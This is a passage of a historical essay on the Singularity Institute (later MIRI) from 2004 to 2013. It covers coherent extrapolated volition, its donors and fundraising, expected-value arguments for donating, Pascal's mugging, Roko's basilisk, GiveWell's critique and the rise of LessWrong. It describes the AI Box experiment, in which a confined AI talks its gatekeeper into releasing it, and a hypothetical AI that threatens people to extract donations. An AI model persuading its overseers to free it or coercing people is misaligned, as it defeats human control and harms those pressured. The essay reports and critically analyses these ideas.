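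In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, published in about May 2004 under the name "Collective Volition", Yudkowsky proposed an answer to the question of whose morality a superintelligent machine should start from. He distinguished what people decide from what they would want with better information. Suppose a diamond is in box B, but you pick box A because you believe the diamond is there. You have decided on A, yet in an important sense you want B, and a helpful friend who knew the truth would hand you B. Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It should then act where those wishes agree and hold back where they conflict.

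This would spare the programmers from writing their own values into the future, and would let humanity outgrow its present prejudices. But people's wishes may not converge however much they learn, and the order in which they learn things might change what they end up wanting. Somebody also has to decide what "the people they wished to be" means before the machine can calculate anything, so the programmers keep more influence than the idea suggests. In 2004, nobody knew how to write any of it as a program.

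Designers had a possible alternative to making a superintelligent AI friendly, which was to confine it and ask it questions. Vinge had argued that such an AI would talk its way out, and Yudkowsky tested the idea in what he called the AI Box experiment. He played the confined AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. According to Timelines Wiki, he persuaded Nathan Russell to release him in March 2002, David McFadzean in July 2002 and Carl Shulman in August 2005. Three games with volunteers and nothing real at stake cannot show how a trained guard would behave. However, they weaken the claim that a careful person could simply refuse, because Yudkowsky succeeded without being superintelligent.

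### Friendly first, but still first

The institute still planned to build the AI itself. *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), the first bulletin from its new executive director, Tyler Emerson, described an upcoming software project as the centrepiece of the institute's work. The project was to produce "the world's first artificial general intelligence", a Friendly seed AI. According to the bulletin, the theoretical framework for the AI was nearly complete, but the theory of friendliness still needed a great deal of work.

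The institute had made the order of those two tasks a rule. It would not begin a project with a major potential for existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's future) until someone had proved that the net result would be good for everyone. Under the *Plan*, the danger had been starting too late. But the institute still wanted to accelerate AI. Its answer to a common question about strategy was that the way to accelerate the singularity was to accelerate AI, and the way to protect it was to make the AI friendly.

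The two aims are compatible only if the proof is finished before anyone else builds a superintelligence, because a rule against building without a proof restrains only the people who accept it. This gave donors a reason to fund the theory urgently, even though the institute had promised not to build anything until the theory was finished.

The institute still had few supporters in early 2004. In March and April it received $7,000 from Edwin Evans, $1,200 from Mikko Rauhala and two one-time gifts of $200, while five other donors pledged a total of $280 a month. It was also looking for people to match up to $10,000 in donations towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and the first of them pledged $2,000. The development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky, and the institute was looking for more.

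In February 2005 the Singularity Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, near the millionaires Yudkowsky had discussed five years earlier. That December one of them, Peter Thiel, began matching donations to the institute.

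## 2003 to 2013: the case for donating, and the objections to it

When Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, began matching donations in December 2005, the Singularity Institute had no seed AI and no finished theory of friendliness. Some of its supporters still thought it was the best charity in the world because so much was at stake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already published the most careful version of that argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

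### Why a utilitarian should wait

Bostrom began by estimating how many possible lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. He supposed that people could one day settle the local supercluster of galaxies, which has around 10^13 stars, and that ten billion people could live around an average star, for a total of 10^23 people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay forgoes roughly 30 trillion lives, and far more if minds can run on computers. Utilitarians who want the largest possible total of happy life, and who count lives that never begin as a loss, seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

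Bostrom concluded that they should put safety first. A delay removes a little from the start of a future that may last billions of years, while extinction removes all of it. Let T be the length of that future in years and p the chance that humanity survives to enjoy it. A precaution that raises p by one percentage point and delays everything by d years is worth taking if

(p + 0.01)(T − d) > pT

If T is a billion years, the acceptable delay is about ten million years when survival is nearly certain without the precaution, and almost twenty million when the odds are even. Bostrom's own figure was "over 10 million years". He thought utilitarians could replace the rule "maximise expected utility" with "minimise existential risk".

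The result depends heavily on whose lives are counted. By Yudkowsky's figures from 2000, which included only people then alive, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is worth 60 million lives, or 400 days of delay. Bostrom accepted that people who care only about those who already exist have more reason to want speed, since existing people will die before a late singularity. Many philosophers also deny that failing to create a happy person harms anyone. But on Yudkowsky's figures, one percentage point still justifies a long delay, so a donor could prefer a careful project to a fast one without caring about future people in distant galaxies.

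### What a dollar might buy

Bostrom ranked the goals, but a donor also has to know how much a gift would advance them. If donors give $10 million to reduce the risk of extinction, and we count only the eight billion people alive in the 2020s, the value of the gift is eight billion multiplied by the change it makes in the chance of survival.

| Rise in the chance of survival | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
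|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 8 million | $1.25 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $1,250 |
| 2.5 in 10 million | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | $1.25 million |

In the top row, each dollar saves 0.8 expected lives, far more than any hospital or vaccine programme can. A good global health charity can save a life for about $5,000, so the gift has to shift the odds by at least 2.5 in 10 million to do as well. In the bottom row, the gift is a terrible use of money.

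Nobody can measure the number in the first column, because humanity will survive or not only once, and nobody will see what would have happened without the gift. Intuition doesn't help much either. "One in a million" and "one in a billion" both sound like "very unlikely", but the gift is four times as good as the health charity at the first probability and 250 times worse at the second.

For donors who count future people, a far smaller shift in the odds is enough. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10^16 people are still to come. The gift then matches the health charity if it shifts the odds by 2 in 10 trillion. The calculation almost certainly favours the gift, provided it helps at all. But the gift might do harm, for instance by getting ambitious programmers interested in building a seed AI. If it is just as likely to cause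 a catastrophe as to prevent one, its expected value is zero, however many lives are at stake.

The institute's staff made calculations of this kind in public. *SIAI*, the outsider's review of the institute's finances, lists a 2009 talk by the researcher Anna Salamon subtitled "A back of the envelope calculation".

### Could one team decide the outcome?

To believe the upper rows of the table, donors need a reason to think that a handful of researchers can affect the fate of the world. A hard takeoff, in which the first self-improving AI leaves every rival behind within days, would give them one, because that AI's goals would determine what happens to everyone and a gift to the right programmers could change those goals. A small institute would have only about as much influence as small institutes usually do if thousands of companies improved AI together over decades.

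Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog Hanson had started two years before. Both expected machines to transform the world, probably faster than most people imagined. They disagreed about whether the change would be local, meaning that a single project would go from obscurity to world power before anyone could catch up.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which says it has found a set of tools that are good at improving one another. It plans to keep the tools to itself, use them to make better ones, and stay quiet until it is strong enough to take over much of the world's industry. He asked readers whether they would invest. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar in the 1960s, when his group built tools to help people think and used them to build more tools. The group invented the mouse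 and an early form of hypertext, but it did not get far ahead of the rest of the industry, and other firms took up its ideas.

Hanson thought history as a whole looked like this. The human economy had doubled about every quarter of a million years under hunting and gathering, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. He expected another jump in the growth rate, and thought the most likely cause was copying human brains into computers. But no village took over the world by inventing farming, and even Britain, which industrialised first, gained only a temporary lead. Knowledge leaked through trade, imitation and migration, and the pioneers relied on other people's inventions.

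Hanson also doubted that one brilliant insight would produce a mind. Douglas Lenat, whose Eurisko program Yudkowsky had admired, later worked on Cyc, a project to give a computer millions of pieces of common-sense knowledge. Hanson agreed with Lenat that intelligence needs a vast stock of knowledge, which a small team cannot easily gather in secret. Yudkowsky thought Cyc's entries were mostly labels that the program did not understand.

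Yudkowsky's main example was the human brain, which is only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet humans went to the Moon. He concluded that a modest change in design can make a mind enormously more capable. He also argued that a smooth takeoff would be a coincidence, because k in the growth equation would have to be very close to 1. An AI that had found a good design could also get much more hardware quickly, by buying it or breaking into other people's computers. Rivals might be unable to copy its discoveries, because a module built for one kind of mind need not work in another.

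Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was reasoning from abstractions, such as "optimisation power" and "recursion", that nobody had tested on cases where the answer was known. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was fitting curves to a history in which the human brain had hardly changed, which gave little evidence about what happens when brains do change. I find both complaints fair, because Hanson had only three economic transitions to work from and Yudkowsky had no past cases. They never agreed, and the institute later published the exchange as an e-book.

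The AI industry of the 2020s has looked more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. Several companies with thousands of staff built systems of similar ability, trained them on much of the world's written knowledge, and copied one another's methods within months. But one general design proved able to learn almost any subject, which would have surprised Yudkowsky less than Hanson. The 2008 dispute was also mainly about what happens once machines do most of the research, which the record of the early 2020s does not cover.

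The answer greatly changes the estimated cost of saving a life. Suppose that $10 million makes one team a percentage point more likely to build its AI safely. If that team has a one in ten chance of being first, and the first AI decides everything, the chance of survival rises by 0.1 percentage points, as in the top row of the table. If the team instead contributes only a ten-thousandth of a worldwide effort, the chance rises by one in a million, and saving a life costs $1,250, which is still cheap. But if change is gradual, people can also notice and repair mistakes. If they can repair 99 out of 100, saving a life costs $125,000.

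### Thiel and the other donors

Thiel's first challenge ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. He matched other people's gifts up to $100,000, about three times what the institute had held at the end of 2004. According to Timelines Wiki, he joined the institute's board of advisors a week before the challenge closed.

In May 2007 Thiel backed a larger challenge, for $400,000, to pay for research on "safe, stable self-improving systems", according to Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007). Thiel's own gifts for 2007 were much smaller than the challenge, at $125,000 according to the tax filings, which also list $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell.

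In December 2010 Thiel invited wealthy people in Silicon Valley to an evening of "Breakthrough Philanthropy" and offered to match each guest's gifts to eight unusual organisations, up to $1,000 per organisation. One was the Singularity Institute. Another wanted to build cities at sea, and a third wanted to cure ageing. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley's Wealthy to Back "Breakthrough" Philanthropic Causes* estimated that 200 people came, so the institute could have received at most about $200,000 in matching funds. Thiel's direct support probably mattered more. When Holden Karnofsky (2011), a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, they put its income for the past year at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists the Thiel Foundation among the donors who have given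 at least $500,000 in total.

Thiel may have made these gifts without accepting the institute's argument. In 2012 Karnofsky wrote that he had found no public statement by Thiel endorsing its specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that AI will be catastrophic by default. Karnofsky thought Thiel might have given because he liked the institute's Singularity Summit conference or ambitious technology of any kind.

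A second large backer, the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, argued openly that humanity would have only one chance to get the transition to machine intelligence right. He and Edwin Evans, one of the institute's early donors, matched gifts up to $125,000 over the winter of 2010 to 2011.

The institute's income grew steadily through these years, though from a very low base. In 2005 it took in at least $133,000, because its income exceeded its reported expenses by that much. Gifts rose sharply in 2006 as large donors arrived, and the three biggest gave $323,000 between them in 2007. In 2008 the institute spent more than it received, for the only time between 2002 and 2009. Its later filings, which ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* has in digital form from 2010, give a fuller picture:

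| Year | Gifts | Conference and other services | Sales of assets | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $432,000 | $195,000 | none | about $627,000 |
| 2010 | $756,000 | $159,000 | none | $915,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $282,000 | none | $946,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $295,000 | $332,000 | $1,634,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,000 | $366,000 | $1,722,000 |

The totals for 2012 and 2013 slightly overstate how well the institute was doing, because about a fifth of each came from selling assets. It sold the Singularity Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, which would also explain why its income from services almost disappeared the next year. Over the five years, the institute brought in about $5.8 million, less than the single gift in the worked example.

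*SIAI*, written by an outsider, reports that Thiel and a few others supplied most of the money, although its author had expected a broad base of enthusiasts giving small sums. Small gifts still allowed the institute to accept more from its richest donors, because American tax law requires a public charity to draw enough of its support from the general public. They also unlocked matching funds, but a match doubles the effect of a gift only if the matcher would otherwise have kept the money or spent it on something less useful, which a donor can rarely know.

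### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post from October 2007, Yudkowsky himself described the best-known problem with reasoning from huge stakes. A stranger asks you for five dollars. If you refuse, he says, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to create and kill a number of people so large that nobody could write out its digits. You don't believe him, but if you give his story any nonzero probability p, and he threatens N people, then refusing results in pN expected deaths, and he can make N as large as he likes.

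Yudkowsky worried that p might not shrink fast enough to offset the growth of N. In the formal theory of induction he favoured, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description, but a few symbols can describe an unimaginably large number. A person who simply maximises expected value therefore has to hand over the five dollars, and then do the same for the next stranger who names a bigger number.

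Hanson suggested a solution. If N people exist, very few of them can decide the fate of all the others, so the chance that you are one of those few should be about 1 in N. The expected loss then stops growing with N. This solution is awkward for the institute's supporters, who also believed they were among a tiny number of people who could decide the fate of an enormous future. But applied strictly, it would also make people disbelieve good evidence that they were in such a position.

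Karnofsky proposed another answer in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011). He treated an estimate of a charity's value as a noisy measurement, to be combined with what one already knows about charities in general. Suppose that the value of charities follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that someone claims a value of X with a margin of error that is also X. The best adjusted estimate is

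X/(1 + X²)

A claim of 1 shrinks to 0.5, a claim of 10 to about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 to 0.001. Past a certain point, a larger claim makes the charity look worse, because larger claims are so much more uncertain. This result depends on assuming that the value of charities follows a bell curve, which makes a charity a thousand times better than a typical good one almost impossible. If the value of charities has a long tail, as the value of companies and scientific papers does, a few enormous successes are likely and the adjustment is much smaller.

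The institute's leaders denied that their case was a Pascal's mugging. They thought that an AI catastrophe was likely enough to be a large risk, that research could make a real difference to that risk, and that nobody should donate because of a tiny probability. But Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he met relied mainly on the idea that "even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity".

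It can be reasonable to act on a very small probability. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and plenty of sensible people vote to influence the result. The $10 million gift would need to shift the odds by only 1 in 4 million to match the health charity. But Gelman and his colleagues could base their estimate on polls and past elections. A donor to the institute had no comparable data, and could reach almost any answer by choosing a different guess.

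### Roko's post

On 23 July 2010 a member of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had set up the year before, gave a much stranger reason to donate. The member, who wrote as Roko, imagined a benevolent superintelligence that does what humanity would want on reflection. People it could have saved would die each day its arrival was delayed, so it might wish that people in the past had given more to bring it about safely. Roko suggested that it might have committed itself to punishing those who had known about existential risk but had not given all their disposable income. People who had never heard the idea would be safe, so reading about it might itself be dangerous. Others later named the idea "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical monster that kills anyone who looks at it.

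Roko used a decision theory of Yudkowsky's to explain why the AI would carry out its threat even though, by the time it exists, it is too late to change what anyone gave. In a similar case, a traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is very good at reading faces will take her to town only if she is going to pay him $100 when they arrive. Once there, she has nothing to gain by paying. But if she is the sort of person who reasons that way, the driver will see it and leave her behind. So if she wants to live, she should be someone who pays even after she has reached town. In Roko's argument, the AI is in the traveller's position and its potential donors are in the driver's.

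The comparison fails because the donors cannot read the AI's face. Let D be the value to the AI of one more person's donations, and C the cost of carrying out the punishment. Let q be the amount by which the AI's real policy of punishing people raises the chance that this person gave. The policy is worth having only if

qD > C

The driver's decision follows what the traveller will do, so in that case q is close to 1. Someone who read Roko's post in 2010 was reacting to the post and would have been just as frightened if the future AI never punished anybody, so for that reader q is close to zero. The AI keeps whatever donations the fear produced and gains nothing by carrying out the threat.

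The story has other weaknesses. People who firmly refuse to give in to blackmail give a blackmailer no reason to threaten them. It is just as easy to imagine an AI that punishes people for having donated, and there is no evidence that either AI is more likely. An AI that did what humanity would want on reflection would presumably not torture people for keeping some of their salary.

Yudkowsky answered with a furious comment that called Roko an idiot, then deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the site for several years. He later explained that he had not thought Roko's version of the threat would work. He said he was angry that Roko had published an idea that Roko himself believed was harmful to read, and he did not want people searching for a version that did work. The ban instead made the post famous and persuaded outsiders that LessWrong's members took it seriously.

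Roko's post frightened a few people. He wrote that one person at the institute had suffered terrible nightmares over the idea. But there is no known case of anyone donating because of it, and the institute's accounts do not suggest one. Gifts rose in 2010, when Thiel gave heavily, and fell in 2011, the first full year after the post. The annual totals rule out a large number of donations made out of fear, though they could easily conceal a few.

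### GiveWell says no

The most serious challenge came from Karnofsky, who shared much of the institute's outlook. He had left finance to help found GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) said that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject, but it did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors.

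Karnofsky kept looking into it, and in 2011 he debated it at length with Tallinn, after a first phone call that also included Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In the exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn hoped for practical tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could usefully design such tools so far in advance. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet, or even the computer, existed.

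In May 2012 he set out his case on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. He had three main objections to its theory.

His first objection was that a "Friendly" superintelligence would be extremely dangerous even if its designers did everything right. Even if they had a formal proof of its safety, checked by a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevant experts, he put the chance of disaster above 90 percent once they switched it on. He argued that the proof might contain a mistake, the formal definition of safety might leave something out, or the machine might misunderstand the world in ways that became apparent only later. Complicated plans usually fail without feedback, he thought, and this one could not be tested first.

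Second, Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent does the same calculation and then acts on the result. He saw no reason why a very intelligent program could not stop after the calculation, as nearly all software does. He thought such a tool could even help people solve the problem of friendliness, and that by concentrating on agents the institute was encouraging the more dangerous design.

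His third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific events. Ordinary software might transform the world long before any general superintelligence appeared, and make theories from 2012 useless. Or programmers might find that making a system intelligent and making it helpful were the same job. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or nearly meaningless.

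These figures on their own do not defeat the case for donating. If the theory has a 10 percent chance of being relevant and, if so, a 10 percent chance of working, which are the limits of those figures, then a finished theory would have a 1 percent chance of saving the world. A gift of $10 million would then match the health charity if it had one chance in 40,000 of being what got the theory finished in time. Karnofsky's case against giving depended more on his other claims: that the institute's approach might increase the danger, that very uncertain estimates deserve little weight, and that the institute was not competent enough to succeed.

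He bluntly criticised the institute's competence. It claimed unusual insight into rational thinking, but he saw no commercial success, major prize or clear innovation to support this. Its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training instead of AI. It had few impressive endorsements given how enormous its claims were, and in 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for later, which he argued would do more for the institute's mission than giving to the institute.

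The institute accepted much of the criticism. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director since November 2011, read a draft and said that the objections were either correct or had never received a clear written answer. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he described recent reforms, including regular checks of the bank accounts by several people, a donor database and a strategic plan. He wrote that he had no management experience and had mostly read expert advice and followed it. When he phoned the institute's advisors, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he couldn't run the organisation and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either, but donors had kept the institute going long enough to find Muehlhauser.

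That admission supports Karnofsky's criticism of the institute's past, but it also complicates his advice. If donors had withheld their money in 2010, as a believer in strict incentives might have recommended, the institute might not have survived long enough to be reformed.

Yudkowsky conceded nothing on tools and agents. He replied that calling a program a tool does not make its mathematics safe, and that designing a safe tool is not much easier than designing a safe agent. One commenter pointed out that a person can check driving directions, but might follow a long and complicated plan without understanding what it would bring about. Another, a system administrator, described how he automated his own work. He would write a program that answered a question, and once it answered reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible. Even after long experience, the results sometimes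 surprised him.

Later events have supported the administrator's account. The AI companies of the 2020s first sold language models that answered questions, then connected them to other software so that they could act by themselves. Karnofsky was right that a very capable program need not begin as an agent with a single built-in goal, but people built agents anyway because they found them more useful. He had anticipated this too, and thought that if people built unsafe agents in a race for power, the remedy would be security measures rather than a theory of friendliness.

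Gifts to the institute doubled between 2011 and 2013, despite Karnofsky's critique. In the same period it sold its conference, changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and turned towards mathematical research. The turn towards research addressed one of Karnofsky's complaints, though the institute's new leaders had begun to change the organization before he published.

Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $500,000 in 2016, and its grant page lists Karnofsky as one of three people whose judgments the page reflects. According to MIRI's *Top Contributors*, Open Philanthropy has since given $15.9 million in all, almost ten times as much as Tallinn.

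## 2006 to 2013: how LessWrong and its sister projects spread the beliefs

Early in 2014 the institute asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in the previous year how they had first come across it. About 35 people answered. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), 21 had found it through Yudkowsky's posts on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and four through his Harry Potter fan fiction. This writing, which brought in about seven in ten of the donors who answered, was mostly about how to think clearly. The survey counted a $3,000 donor the same as a $500,000 one, but three people, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, Thiel and Tallinn, supplied $875,000 of the year's roughly $1.66 million.

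### Rationality as a way in

In April 2003, Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers and that he meant to write a book on rationality to attract talent, according to Timelines Wiki. Yudkowsky (2009) later explained his reasoning in *And Say No More of It*, writing that he had spent years trying to launch a singularity movement directly, and "it just wasn't getting traction."

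He blamed this on what his audience didn't know. He told an interviewer in 2011 that AI research cannot compete for donations with a charity for kittens with rare diseases unless people already understand why their feelings are a poor guide to where money does the most good. So he had gone back to explain the basics, and he thought the institute had grown faster since.

Yudkowsky planned first to teach readers to reason well, and in particular to "shut up and multiply", which means working out the expected value of a choice and acting on the answer even when it feels wrong. Only afterwards would he invite some of them to support his cause. He insisted on the word "some" because he believed an ulterior motive works only when the person who has it also pursues the stated purpose for its own sake. A writer who keeps steering the conversation towards his cause, he thought, will write badly about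 rationality. He added that if Friendly AI were not a problem, he would probably be giving more or less his whole life to human rationality, and would have started years earlier.

If Yudkowsky described his motives accurately, recruitment explains why he took up the project when he did, but he cared enough about rationality to have taught it anyway. The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), written by his colleagues, was more businesslike. It listed LessWrong and the wider rationality community as a resource for recruiting supporters, and called that community a critical source of funding and talent. None of this was secret, and Yudkowsky published his motives on the blog itself, where potential recruits could read them.

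### The blogs and the Harry Potter story

In November 2006, Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about how human judgement goes wrong. An early list of its 21 contributors, preserved in Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, includes Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney from the Extropians' mailing list, and Carl Shulman, who had played a gatekeeper in the AI Box experiment. The list also includes economists and philosophers with no obvious interest in superintelligence, and they gave the blog a respectability that SL4 had never had.

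Yudkowsky posted there almost daily for long stretches. Each post built on earlier ones and linked back to them, and readers came to call the collection the Sequences. Its subjects include probability theory, psychology experiments, evolution, quantum mechanics, ethics and AI. Following one post about AI could mean reading twenty on other subjects, and readers who came for the psychology kept encountering AI as an example. In late 2008, a commenter on *What I Think, If Not Why* complained that there had been no visible progress since 2004. The reply cited the blog's traffic, by then more than 250,000 page views a month.

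Some readers found the singularity posts tiresome, and in February 2009 Yudkowsky apologised to them for having "polluted your blog". He was about to open a second site, LessWrong, where anyone could write and readers could vote posts up or down. At his request, the site banned discussion of Friendly AI and the singularity for its first two months. He wanted a general audience, and he thought some subjects, such as quantum mechanics, tend to make people a little crazy even when claims about them are true.

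Yudkowsky also had a more unusual reason, which concerned motivation. Someone who hands out leaflets for rationality can see the good in it straight away, but leaflets for Friendly AI lead first to interest, then to funding, theorists, a theory, and finally a program. He had noticed that the thrill of the last step made the earlier ones seem dull, so people did not do them. The ban dismayed one reader, who had come two months earlier purely for the AI material.

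LessWrong opened to general posting on 5 March 2009, with Yudkowsky's old posts as its first content. By August 2011 the institute counted more than 100,000 unique visitors a month. It also listed local groups in London, New York, Paris, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Washington and over 20 other places, where members met to practise rationality and talk. Most of these visitors never gave the institute anything. Even if all 21 large donors who came through the blogs had visited in the same month, they would have been about one visitor in 5,000.

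The ban lapsed, and the site never became the shared home for many causes that Yudkowsky had hoped for. One member later argued, in a comment on Yudkowsky's announcement, that LessWrong had to separate from the institute. Another asked why no other cause recruited there, although Yudkowsky had repeatedly said they were welcome.

Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. It reached people who would never have opened a blog about probability. In this version, an Oxford professor has raised Harry and taught him science, and Harry arrives at Hogwarts determined to find out by experiment how magic works. Yudkowsky has said that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience, so readers who want to feel what it is like to reason well need a character who does it. In a 2013 survey, a quarter of LessWrong's users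 said they had found the site through the story.

### Counting lives

The Sequences rarely ask for money. They teach general lessons. The case for the institute also depends on several of these lessons, but a reader can accept every lesson and still reject the case.

*Scope Insensitivity*, a post from 2007, begins with an experiment in which researchers asked people what they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group heard that 2,000 birds were at risk, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Yudkowsky argued that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and pay according to how that picture makes them feel, so the number of birds has little effect on the amount.

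In *Circular Altruism*, from January 2008, he turned to choices under uncertainty. With 500 people in danger, you can save 400 for certain, or take a 90 percent chance of saving all 500 and a 10 percent chance of saving nobody. Most people prefer the certainty, although the gamble saves more lives on average:

500 × 0.9 = 450

He then reworded the same choice as one between 100 people dying for certain and a 10 percent chance that all 500 die. With this wording, most people gamble. It makes no sense to switch options because of the wording, and Yudkowsky's remedy was to "shut up and multiply."

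The argument extends easily to AI. If feelings don't grow with the number of victims, human extinction will feel about as bad as a large earthquake, and people will give it far too little attention unless they do the arithmetic. But the arithmetic requires both the number of lives at stake and the probability that a gift will save them. The bird example shows that people are careless about the number of lives, but is no evidence of how likely a gift is to save them. Someone who fully accepts this lesson can still spend every spare dollar on malaria nets, where the probability is known fairly well. A person can also prefer the certain 400 without being confused, because they mind the chance of saving nobody, provided they keep that preference when the choice is reworded.

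### Goblins in the closet

A second lesson is that an idea can sound silly and be true. Yudkowsky made this point some years later in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, when the science journalist John Horgan asked him why it was wrong to call the singularity an escapist, pseudoscientific fantasy. He answered that Horgan was trying to predict facts about computers by psychoanalysing people. Some people will be escapist whether or not machines can improve themselves, he argued, so their escapism is hardly evidence either way. Even if only foolish people believe there are goblins in your closet, the rational way to find out is to "go in your closet and look".

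Nobody could yet observe directly how far AI would advance, so Yudkowsky recommended looking for indirect evidence. For example, if AI were bound to stall near human ability, one would expect chess programs to have stalled there too, but they did not.

The rule about goblins is a good one, and by that rule the singularity deserves consideration. But there are far more strange ideas than anyone has time to investigate. Ridicule is a crude filter, but most of what it rejects is rubbish. Without it, readers have to rely on argument, and a skilled writer can make a weak argument persuasive, particularly when the evidence that would settle the matter is decades away.

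Yudkowsky taught a defence against this too. Adding details to a story makes it sound more plausible but also makes it less probable, since every detail has to be true. In 1982 one group of professional forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a break in diplomatic relations as more likely than another group rated a break in relations alone. Yudkowsky used this example with Horgan to dismiss a question about becoming a superintelligent cyborg, because he saw no reason to add the cyborg detail. He had explained the same fallacy at the institute's 2009 conference, which irritated a reporter for The New Atlantis (2009), who objected that plausible does not mean probable.

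The lesson also weakens the institute's own case for donations, which is a chain of claims, so a diligent reader could finish the Sequences less inclined to give.

### Why our kind can't cooperate

In March and April 2009, while the ban on AI was in force, Yudkowsky wrote a series called *The Craft and the Community* about how rationalists might organise. One of its essays, *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, compares two appeals for money. At the synagogue of his childhood, the rabbi and the treasurer explained what the congregation needed, and members called out their pledges from their seats. Yudkowsky later sent an appeal for a nonprofit, which he was careful not to name, to several mailing lists full of programmers and science-fiction readers. People immediately began posting their reasons for not giving. Others gave, some with warm private notes, but none of them said so on the lists, so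 anyone who read only the lists would have concluded that nobody supported the appeal.

He thought people who pride themselves on independence find it easy to object in public and embarrassing to agree. He considered a group that could not tolerate agreement irrational, just as he did one that could not tolerate disagreement. When donors who would otherwise have stayed silent speak up, they correct a false impression. But if speaking up becomes customary while doubters tire of repeating themselves, newcomers get the opposite false impression.

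A companion essay, *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, reprinted on the site Read the Sequences, covers what the group should cooperate on. Yudkowsky observed that many causes, from atheism to the legalisation of marijuana, need supporters who think a little more clearly than usual, and called this a "not-so-hidden agenda" of LessWrong. The institute was an extreme example of such a cause. He proposed a bargain in which each cause teaches some rationality and mentions the others, so that each loses a few of the people it has taught and gains some taught by the others. The bargain works only if everyone can stop talking about their own cause for a while, "even though it is the best cause ever". If one group keeps its recruits to itself, the others can stop mentioning it.

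The essay includes advice about fundraising. The incoming president of an unnamed organisation had told Yudkowsky that it was getting nowhere by saying that donating to it was the best thing anyone could do. The X Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for feats such as private spaceflight, was doing very well by telling rich people that it had a cool thing for them to do. Yudkowsky agreed, reasoning that claiming to be the best carries a much heavier burden of proof and makes people feel worse about gifts they have already made. He also thought people keep money for different purposes in separate mental accounts, so hearing of a second cause may increase the total they give.

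In 2000 he had compared the Extropy Institute with the Red Cross by lives saved per dollar. Now he wanted to confine such comparisons to a special corner of the site, for readers willing to weigh causes that coldly. A reader could agree with the whole essay and support any of the causes in it, or none. The essay got LessWrong's regulars into the habit of treating a donation to prevent an AI catastrophe as one respectable option among several, which was far from how most people saw it.

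### The Summits

The institute also held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in May 2006 and six more by October 2012, in the Bay Area and New York. By 2011, about 1,000 people attended each year, and the event made a small profit. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) advertised a programme with Kurzweil, Vinge, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research.

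Most speakers talked about whatever interested them. According to *The Singularity Wars*, an insider's history from 2013, the purpose was to have "geek heroes" endorse the institute's seriousness, if not its views, by agreeing to appear. Such an endorsement is weak evidence about AI. In 2011 Karnofsky told the staff that many impressive people were loosely connected with the institute but few explicitly endorsed its mission.

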